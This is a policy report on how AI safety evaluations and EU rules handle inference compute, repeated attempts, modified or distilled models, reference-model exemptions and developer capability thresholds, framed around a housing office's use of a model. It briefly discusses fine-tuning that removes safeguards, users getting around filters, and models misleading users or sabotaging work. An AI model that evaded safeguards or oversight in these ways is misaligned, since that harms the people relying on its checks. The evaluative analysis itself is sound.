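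Much of the recent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, describes tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. Models from November 2025 onwards made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which almost anyone could afford. AISI gave a hypothetical example of a model whose success rate rises from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold.

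AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* explains why tests with small token budgets understate what a model can do. Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best recent models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

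Most of those results come from hacking tasks, though AISI also found the link between tokens and human working time in software engineering. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, who also work mainly at AISI, ran six models on five other benchmarks with larger budgets than those usually published (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The gains below are averages over the six models, in percentage points.

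| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

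The two programming benchmarks already had large budgets, which leaves less to gain from raising them. HealthBench had the smallest budget, yet its scores still hardly changed. McFadyen and colleagues think that extra compute helps when a task lets the model search, revise or check its work, but they acknowledge that a different set-up might have produced a larger gain on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

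Reading a payslip looks more like answering a medical question than breaking into a network, so extra tokens might not improve the county's results much, though nobody has tested this. The county also has to consider that its results could be lower than the benchmark suggests, which safety researchers seldom worry about. This could happen if the developer scored 91 per cent with a generous reasoning budget and the county buys the cheapest setting.

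An assessor can tell whether a test budget was too small by asking for scores at several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the gain per tenfold increase in budget by dividing the gain over the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3. They describe growth as weak when this rate is below 1 point. If a score rises from 28.5 to 30 per cent over the last doubling, the rate is 1.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 5 points, so the score is still climbing and the assessor should treat 30 per cent as a minimum.

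Other research gives less cause for concern. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), models achieved most of their successes with fewer than 2.5 million tokens, and the choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else. AISI dates the change to models from November 2025 onwards, which may explain some of the disagreement. The effect of more spending also depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), it raised scores on a benchmark of attacks but did not meaningfully improve them on one where agents investigated security incidents as defenders. A single multiplier for "more compute" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these uses of the same models.

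### What researchers propose for inference compute

The simplest proposal is to publish a curve of performance over a range of budgets. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to do this and to state how many submissions they allowed and what feedback the model received. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown proposed updating developers' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", below which a low score is weak evidence about the model. Curves cost more to produce than single scores, particularly for hard tasks, where each small gain takes a much larger budget.

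Changing the legal thresholds is harder. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Ord considered a threshold that would also cover models with as little as 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, if their developers had trained them further to benefit from heavy inference. He thought this would be more complex and have less clear boundaries. His main objection to counting inference directly was that the present rules regulate dangerous objects, whereas a combined threshold would depend on what each user does with them. Erben and colleagues similarly leave inference out of a developer's total because customers add inference techniques later, but they would count it when a developer builds it into training.

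It is also uncertain how much inference weakens the existing thresholds. In his first paper, in February 2025, Ord wrote of inference breaking the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds, but acknowledged that many techniques plateau, after which no amount of extra compute helps. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) wrote only that the shift could "potentially undermine" measures that rely on compute thresholds.

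A regulator could instead monitor inference as it happens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that this would be more intrusive than tracking large training runs, because someone would have to find out what people were using the compute for. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict use at this stage and judged that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. That judgment assumes a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium skill. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a state that wanted to evade them. Ansari also objects that checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not, and the county's queries would contain tenants' payslips.

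The EU's Code partly addresses inference compute. Developers who sign it run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, and inference compute is one of the measures suggested for setting them. A smaller model run with a very large amount of inference compute would not be covered, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. For now, an office that wants to know how its inference settings compare with the developer's has to ask the developer.

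### Repeated attempts and a 20 per cent cutoff

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 per cent of attempts. Testers measure 5 per cent, so the model is below the cutoff. The developer then releases it in a product that lets users try the task as often as they like.

Let p be the chance of success in one attempt and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

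P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the same model has an 18.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 22.6 per cent chance in five, which is above the 20 per cent cutoff. The chance rises to 40 per cent with ten attempts and 92 per cent with fifty. The cutoff therefore means little without a stated number of attempts, and a test with one attempt can't show that a product allowing fifty falls below it.

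The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that attempts are independent. If the software always returns the same answer to the same question, fifty attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The same is true when the model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula on 128 mathematics problems and found that it described each problem well. The average success rate over all the problems rose more slowly, because a few very hard problems stayed unsolved after many attempts.

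The difference can be large. In each row of the next table, single attempts succeed 5 per cent of the time on average, and attempts on the same task are independent.

| How the 5 per cent arises | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5 per cent chance | 23% | 92% |
| Half the tasks have a 10 per cent chance, the rest none | 20% | 50% |
| One task in ten has a 50 per cent chance, the rest none | 10% | 10% |

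An assessor who has only the average can't tell which row applies. The first row gives the highest figure that independent attempts can reach, so it serves as a cautious estimate. A developer who wants to argue for a lower figure should show the results task by task. A small number of test runs also makes the measured success rate uncertain. One success in twenty runs is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 25 per cent.

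Repeated attempts can also do better than the formula predicts if the model learns from its failures. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the system told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not.

The second assumption is that someone can recognise a success. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) separates two steps, in which the model produces at least one correct answer and a checker then picks it out. A hacker knows at once when a password works. A person with five different answers to a legal question and no way to judge them can only choose at random, and will be right 5 per cent of the time, the same as with one attempt. If a checker picks out the correct answer half the time when there is one, five attempts succeed about 11 per cent of the time.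 Failed attempts may also have consequences, such as a locked account, that limit how many are possible.

By the same arithmetic, repeated readings can also harm eligible tenants. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of eligible applicants each time it reads a file, and the system rereads the file whenever a document arrives. If one flag is enough to stop the payment, an eligible tenant who sends five documents has up to a 23 per cent chance of losing it. The chance would stay closer to 5 per cent if the same faded payslip caused the error every time. If the office acted only when at least three of five readings flagged the tenant, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent with independent errors, though the system would probably also miss more ineligible applications. The share of flags that are mistaken also depends on how many applicants are ineligible, which the office has to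 estimate from its own cases. The manager can check how independent the errors are by running a hundred old applications through the system five times each and counting how many get inconsistent results.

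## Reusing an earlier safety assessment for a modified or related model

The deployed model may also differ from the one the developer originally assessed. The supplier of the county's software may have trained the model further on old benefit files. Or the developer may have released a newer model and tested it less thoroughly because it closely resembles one that passed a full assessment. In either case, anyone who relies on the earlier findings needs a reason to think they still apply.

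When a company modifies someone else's model, the European Commission looks at how much training the modification took. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer releasing a model similar to one it has already assessed may compare the two models' test scores and risks.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

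Modifiers often don't know the original model's training compute because many developers don't disclose it. A modifier that also can't estimate it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. For an original model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The second figure can be far stricter than the ordinary rule. Suppose a company uses 10²³ FLOP to modify a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just below the systemic-risk threshold. That is about 1 per cent of the original compute, but three times the fallback value. The company becomes a provider if it cannot estimate the original compute, but not if the developer disclosed it.

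A modifier above the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and provide a copyright policy and public summary for the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission's questions-and-answers page mentions only the documentation duty, so a company that read nothing else could badly underestimate its duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

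The one-third rule applies only to other companies. If the original developer changes its model after the main training run begins, the Commission still regards it as the same model, and the developer must keep assessing its systemic risks. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by renaming a version, but what is legally the same model may behave differently six months later.

The Commission chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it wanted a proportion because the same data costs more to process on a larger model. If the modifier updates all the parameters, N in the formula for training compute is the same in both runs and cancels out, which leaves only D, the number of tokens:

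(6 × N × D of the modification) ÷ (6 × N × D of the original) = D of the modification ÷ D of the original

For ordinary fine-tuning, a modifier crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, and to change its systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

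### Small modifications with large effects

However, the content of the data can matter more than the quantity. In the mathematics example, fine-tuning with about 2 per cent of the original compute raised a small model's score by 23 points. A similar amount could make a model expert in toxic chemistry or weaken its safeguards. Some changes take no training. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights with less numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It usually makes the model somewhat worse, so a supplier could lower the accuracy of the county's model by quantising it.

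No one can work out in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, considered whether developers could set a bound on this change before release. They knew of no technique that did so and doubted that one would appear soon.

The Commission's criterion is partly defensible. It is only indicative, and officials must still assess case by case whether the model has changed significantly, so a small modification with a dramatic effect could in principle make its author a provider. Signatories of the Code must also test whether their safeguards withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, so the original developer should have anticipated some small modifications. But a modifier that calculates 2 per cent, files the result and stops there is doing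 what the Commission invites it to do on its questions-and-answers page.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing what the original and modified models do. They are outside experts, and their views are not the Commission's. But the Joint Research Centre says their expert group helped to inform the guidelines, so the Commission probably knew of this alternative when it chose to use compute.

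Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to compare a modified or related model with one already assessed. The first uses capability profiles, which record a model's level in four broad areas. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists these as attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences in the four areas, whether each is a rise or a fall. If a modification raises one level by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.3, the distance is 0.4. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because small changes in the same direction add up over a series of modifications.

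The other method compares the models' answers question by question and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the original and modified models both score 91 per cent on a test with four options per question. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 0.91 × 0.91, or 82.8 per cent, of the questions. They would choose the same wrong option on another 0.09 × 0.09 ÷ 3, or 0.3 per cent, so the expected agreement is about 0.83. If the two versions give the same answer to 95 per cent of the questions, their chance-adjusted agreement score is 0.70. If they give the same answer to only 85 per cent, the score is 0.11, barely better than chance. In the second case they make most of their mistakes on different questions, even though their accuracy is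 the same.

A housing office can use the second method without any legal threshold. It can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred applications and look at every case where the results differ.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to use capability profiles to decide whether a general-purpose model is new, because such models are defined by their wide range of abilities. They accept that a profile would miss an improvement confined to a few tasks. Comparing models' answers would catch a narrow change, but only if the chosen test covers it. Their profiles and chosen distance measure leave out propensities, which are a model's tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or misleading its users. They note that a model's risk can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave adding propensities to future work. Their preferred method would therefore probably miss a modification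 that only removed safeguards.

They also decline to set a threshold, which they regard as a policy decision. The proposal can't yet classify any model, and it would require extensive tests of every modified version. To reduce the testing, they suggest experiments to find out whether simpler measures, including compute and the amount of data, predict changes in behaviour. If those experiments succeeded, regulators might return to a compute test with better evidence for where to set the threshold.

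They think that whether a modification produces a new model should not depend on who made it. A developer's own update could then produce a new model, which is not possible under the Commission's guidelines. This change would affect customers immediately.

### The safe reference model

Under Appendix 2 of the Code's safety chapter, a developer can reduce its obligations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a new model might qualify with respect to biological weapons risk but not cyberattack risk.

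A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It has completed the Code's full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable and the Commission's AI Office has its report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 meets this condition automatically.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code's drafters assumed this for a developer's own models.
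- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The exception for older models weakens the meaning of "safe", because a model can meet the first condition by date alone, whether or not anyone has assessed it under the Code. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all meet it this way, and the Code's chairs named them as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code appeared. The drafters presumably made the exception because no model could have completed the process on the day they published it.

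The developer must also not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the risk could arise from the new model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer must know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and have no other reason to think it has increased. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.

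Because benchmark scores are uncertain, the European Commission requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but gives no number. If both models answer 60 per cent of 200 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them extends about 10 points either way. With 2,000 questions, it extends about 3 points. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows the interval. A model that matches the reference model's score on a short test may therefore be noticeably more capable than the reference model. The safety margin covers the scores, the known differences and the developer's knowledge of the reference model, but not the developer's judgment that no new risk scenario is foreseeable.

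If the new model qualifies for a systemic risk, the developer does not have to bring in independent external evaluators to test it for that risk before release, give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated report that it must otherwise send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. The developer must still do its own evaluation of the model and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

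The developer can mostly omit scrutiny by outsiders, although it also chooses the benchmarks and decides which differences are negligible. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, that the AI Office still depends partly on providers' own criteria, and that providers don't have to disclose their choices about what counts as a conclusive evaluation. When a developer reuses an assessment, the AI Office at least receives a justification. A Dutch municipality that wants to rely on the same comparison may find that the developer has published nothing about it.

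A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after an incident that gives reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, although the rest of the Code still requires it to keep that model's risks acceptable. During that time, a customer could be relying on a comparison with a model that no longer counts as safe.

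### Two specialist versions of one model

Consider a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A third of that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two companies each use 10²² FLOP, or 0.02 per cent of the original compute, to train a specialist version. If the model has 400 billion parameters, this is enough to train on about 4 billion tokens, roughly the text of 30,000 books. One company trains its version on old benefit applications and sells it to municipalities, while the other uses virology papers and laboratory protocols.

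| Test | Version trained on benefit applications | Version trained on virology |
|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | Far below the line; the company is not a provider | The same |
| Distance between capability profiles | Probably small; nobody has set a threshold | Probably small, since specialist knowledge is not one of the four areas |
| Agreement between answers | Lower on questions about benefit claims | Lower on questions about biology |
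| Comparison with the original as reference model | Probably qualifies for every systemic risk | Probably fails for biological weapons; may qualify for other risks |

Both companies would stay below the threshold even if they didn't know how much compute the original model was trained with, because 10²² FLOP is 0.3 per cent of the fallback value for a model with systemic risk. They would have to train on about 7 trillion tokens to cross the ordinary threshold.

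The comparison with a reference model is the most likely to identify the virology version as dangerous, because it includes a benchmark for the relevant risk. But neither company has to make that comparison, since neither is a provider. The last row of the table describes what would happen if the original developer had made both versions itself and wanted to use the reference-model route.

The version for municipalities passes almost every test but could still be unfit for its purpose. For example, it might have learned from the old files to treat a foreign surname as a sign of fraud. The question-by-question comparison could reveal this only if it included pairs of applications that are identical except for the name.

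### Ways around the rules

A company that wants a large model's abilities without its duties can also use distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "parent". Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the parent need not count towards the student's total.

Suppose a company uses a parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to generate 1 trillion tokens of training text. At about 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The company then trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated text. At 6 operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. If the generated text is publicly accessible, the company can leave out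 the compute used to generate it and report 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The result would be different if the company had started from the parent's weights. The Commission requires a developer that merges existing weights into a new model, or uses them as a starting point, to include the compute used to train them. It does not require this when a developer only copies the parent's behaviour.

The guidelines limit this loophole. A student model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models has systemic risk regardless of its total compute, and the Commission can still designate it. A developer that distils its own model also gains less from the loophole than an outsider would, because the Commission treats the developer's further work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. In the remaining cases, someone has to notice how capable the student is, because its capabilities can't be inferred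 from its compute.

A series of modifications might escape notice in a similar way. If four companies in turn each added 30 per cent of the original training compute, the additions would total 120 per cent of what the original model took. The guidelines' section on modifiers has no explicit rule for adding these steps together. For the model in the example, each step would cost around $10 million at Erben and colleagues' price for compute, which is more than most modifiers would spend but which a large company could easily afford.

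The reference-model route has the same problem, but it builds up over several releases. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly prevent a developer from using each release as the reference model for the next. If every release scores one point higher and the developer treats one point as negligible, the fifth successor will score five points higher than the last model that outsiders tested. An official can ask the supplier which model outsiders last tested, and when they tested it.

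### An unchanged model in a new setting

These rules are not much help when the model stays the same and the setting changes. Suppose a Dutch municipality has used a model to summarise council minutes and now wants it to screen benefit claims. The new use involves no training, so the one-third rule does not apply. Comparing behaviour would show no difference, because the municipality would be comparing the model with itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat new instructions, tools and surrounding software as changes to the system, not to the model.

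Under the reference-model route, the benchmark scores are necessarily equal, and the developer knows of no difference in capabilities or safeguards. Only the question about foreseeable risk scenarios depends on the deployment setting. That question concerns systemic risks, and the required safety margin does not apply to the answer. A developer that has never thought about benefit claims can honestly report that it foresees no new ones.

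Giving a model access to different tools makes it a different version under the Code's glossary, and each comparison with a reference model covers only one version. If the municipality's supplier connects the model to tax records, the developer's earlier comparison may no longer apply. A change in who uses the model or in its consequences for citizens does not create a new version.

Elsewhere, the Code requires a developer to update its report to the AI Office when a material change in how people use the model, or in the systems that contain it, undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the risks. Giving the model more tools or inference compute can also require an update. The developer must finish the update before releasing a deliberate change to the model, but it has a reasonable time to update the report after a change in how customers use the model.

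The developer also has to know about the change. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that their monitoring after release can include analysing actual use, according to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Current practice seems narrower. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have largely focused on standard external deployment and have been less consistent in covering settings, such as trusted-access programmes, that can materially change a model's biological risk. If developers overlook such settings when the risk is a biological weapon, they are unlikely to examine how a municipality's benefits office uses their model.

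The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems address the municipality's situation more directly. Under those rules, changing the purpose a system was assessed for counts as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment, even if the model inside it is the same. Such a change can also bring a system under the high-risk rules for the first time. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a use that is not high-risk and later repurposed for one that is. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that these rules can't be applied to general-purpose models themselves, because such models have no intended purpose to change.

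Until the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, the municipality can cite the developer's earlier assessment for the systemic risks it covered, if the municipality uses the same model version and tools. But it has to produce its own evidence of the accuracy and fairness of its decisions on benefit claims.

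## Applying a developer's capability threshold to a particular release

The county memo's second ground is that the model is below the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. To reach such a finding, a developer describes a threat, chooses tests to stand in for it, decides which score would rule it out and allows some room for error. To release the model, the developer must also decide who may use it and with which safeguards, but the memo leaves out that decision.

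### What the thresholds describe

Developers publish their capability thresholds in safety frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, two of which, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

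CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only in the hundreds. The other two thresholds cover models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, and models that greatly speed up research, including AI research.

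OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

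Developers set thresholds for different capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one for hacking, but Anthropic's policy does not. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds that omission odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough to need a threshold. Two suppliers could therefore each tell the county that their model is below every threshold, even though they tested for different capabilities.

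### From a threat to a score

Developers cannot directly test whether a model would help someone kill thousands of people, so they look for a step that stops most would-be attackers today and test the model on that. For a known pathogen, the step might be working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, so a developer might write 100 questions about failed procedures.

Suppose the developer's experts think a model would give a novice real help once it could answer 60 per cent of the questions on a 100-question test. The developer has to set the cutoff lower than that, because chance alone can move a score by about 10 points either way, determined users might get 10 points more out of the model than the testers did, and the developer might improve the model by 5 points before testing it again. Subtracting all three leaves a cutoff of 35 per cent. A model that scores 28 per cent is below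 the threshold even with these allowances. If a model scores 42 per cent, the developer can't rule out that it has reached the threshold, though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

An analyst might instead combine the three allowances as if they were independent random errors:

√(10² + 10² + 5²) = 15

That would put the cutoff at 45 per cent and clear the model that scored 42. It would be a mistake here, because only the 10 points allowed for chance can go in either direction. Determined users and later improvements both raise the true figure.

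The 60 per cent is the least certain number because it depends on experts' judgement of what a test score means in a real laboratory. The one randomised trial of AI help for novices in a laboratory used models from mid-2025.

A low score on the test can show that the model is below the threshold if the testers tried hard enough to get its best performance, since a model that can't explain why a procedure failed is unlikely to coach anyone through it. A high score doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold, because answering questions is easier than making a weapon.

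### How long a safety margin lasts

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic called for a buffer in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level. Anthropic (2026) says in its notes on successive versions of the policy that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

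Even a reliable buffer of that kind would last for less time as progress speeds up. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better algorithms. If that is a year's growth, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, since log 6 ÷ log 9 is 0.82 of a year. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the same buffer would last about five months, which is within the three to six months between Anthropic's general risk assessments.

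Google DeepMind addresses this with an "alert threshold", a test score at which a model might reach a critical capability level before the developer tests it again. The cutoff leaves room for the improvement expected between tests, as the 5 points did in the example.

### What the EU Code asks developers to justify

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to write down such choices. Under Measure 4.1, they define risk tiers for each of four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though developers may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached.

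Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for weak elicitation and other errors in the tests, and for safeguards that people may get around. The 25 points in the example allow for test errors and later improvements, but not for people getting around safeguards. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

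Developers must justify how their use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. A developer that relied on the 60 per cent figure would have to explain why a novice using a model just below that figure would still fail. The European Commission also requires each framework to include a general description of the safeguards for every tier and an estimate of when the developer will exceed the highest tier it has reached. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

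OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks and a separate step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic uses a "Tier 2" for harmful manipulation, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no manipulation threshold. Anthropic covers legal requirements beyond that policy in separate documents, so the tier probably comes from one of them.

### When the tests cannot decide

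Recent models score near the maximum on many tests. These tests are saturated, meaning they can't distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one, so their results no longer rule out much. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like.

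The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report Anthropic published with the model, gives an example. Anthropic ran a simulated influence campaign with a "helpful-only" variant, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, and it scored within the range for Tier 2 manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but simulated people may be easier to persuade than real ones, which would make the score too high, whereas a saturated test may hide how much more the model can do.

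A developer that adds safeguards only after its tests show that a model has crossed a threshold is more likely to release the model without them if the tests are poor. Under the alternative policy, which safety researchers call precautionary classification, the developer adds safeguards unless its tests rule the threshold out, so poor tests encourage caution. The news site gentic.news argues that the gap between what tests measure and what thresholds describe biases decisions towards finding that a threshold has not been crossed, and suggests intermediate warning levels to correct this.

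OpenAI has used the precautionary approach for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into practice systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI responded by planning and testing as if each new model could reach High. A 49-point rise in three months would use up most safety margins, so it made sense to treat the next model as having crossed the threshold.

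### From the model to the release in four cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have each released models in 2026 whose general level of ability did not settle who could use them.

| Release | Evidence about the model | Evidence about users, access and safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests and expert assessments of its hacking ability | How well the safeguards resist abuse; monitoring | Critical in cybersecurity; full cyber capabilities for a small group |
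| GPT-6 Cyber | Flaws found and exploited in real software | OpenAI's vetting of security customers | Critical in cybersecurity; available to selected customers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Shared, since both are the same underlying model | Fable has extra filters | One model released under two names with different safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Assessment against both weapons thresholds | Protections that Anthropic attaches to CB-1 | Treated as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2 |

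In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to break into many well-defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

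That finding applies to the model "with the right tools and access", and a release can withhold both. Most customers therefore got a version of Astra without its full cyber capabilities. Whether that version is safe enough depends on how well the restrictions hold. Tests of Astra's hacking ability show how bad it would be if the restrictions failed, but not how likely they are to hold.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. This is stronger evidence than a practice exercise, because the flaws were in software that people use. But it isn't quite evidence for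 the whole definition of Critical. The model "helped" and researchers "used" it, so the totals don't show how much it did on its own.

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers who do authorised security work, an arrangement known as tiered access. A developer can relax a safeguard for people with a good reason to need the ability, if it checks them first. Anthropic described the same idea in 2024, when it planned to assess partners by their trustworthiness and how beneficial their use would be. It called the vetting a compensating control because it makes up for weaker filters. The developer therefore clears a customer's account to use the restricted tier for a stated purpose, and the customer can't transfer that clearance to a colleague with another purpose.

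Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable adds classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers for dangerous content and can block them. A test of the shared model's knowledge of biology applies to both versions, but a test of how hard it is to get weapons advice applies only to the version tested.

The filters could also affect the housing office's ordinary work. A tenant's letter asking for help might describe pesticide poisoning in the flat, and a filter for chemical weapons could conceivably block it. Finding out whether this happens would require testing Fable on such letters, because the biology results from Mythos don't measure it.

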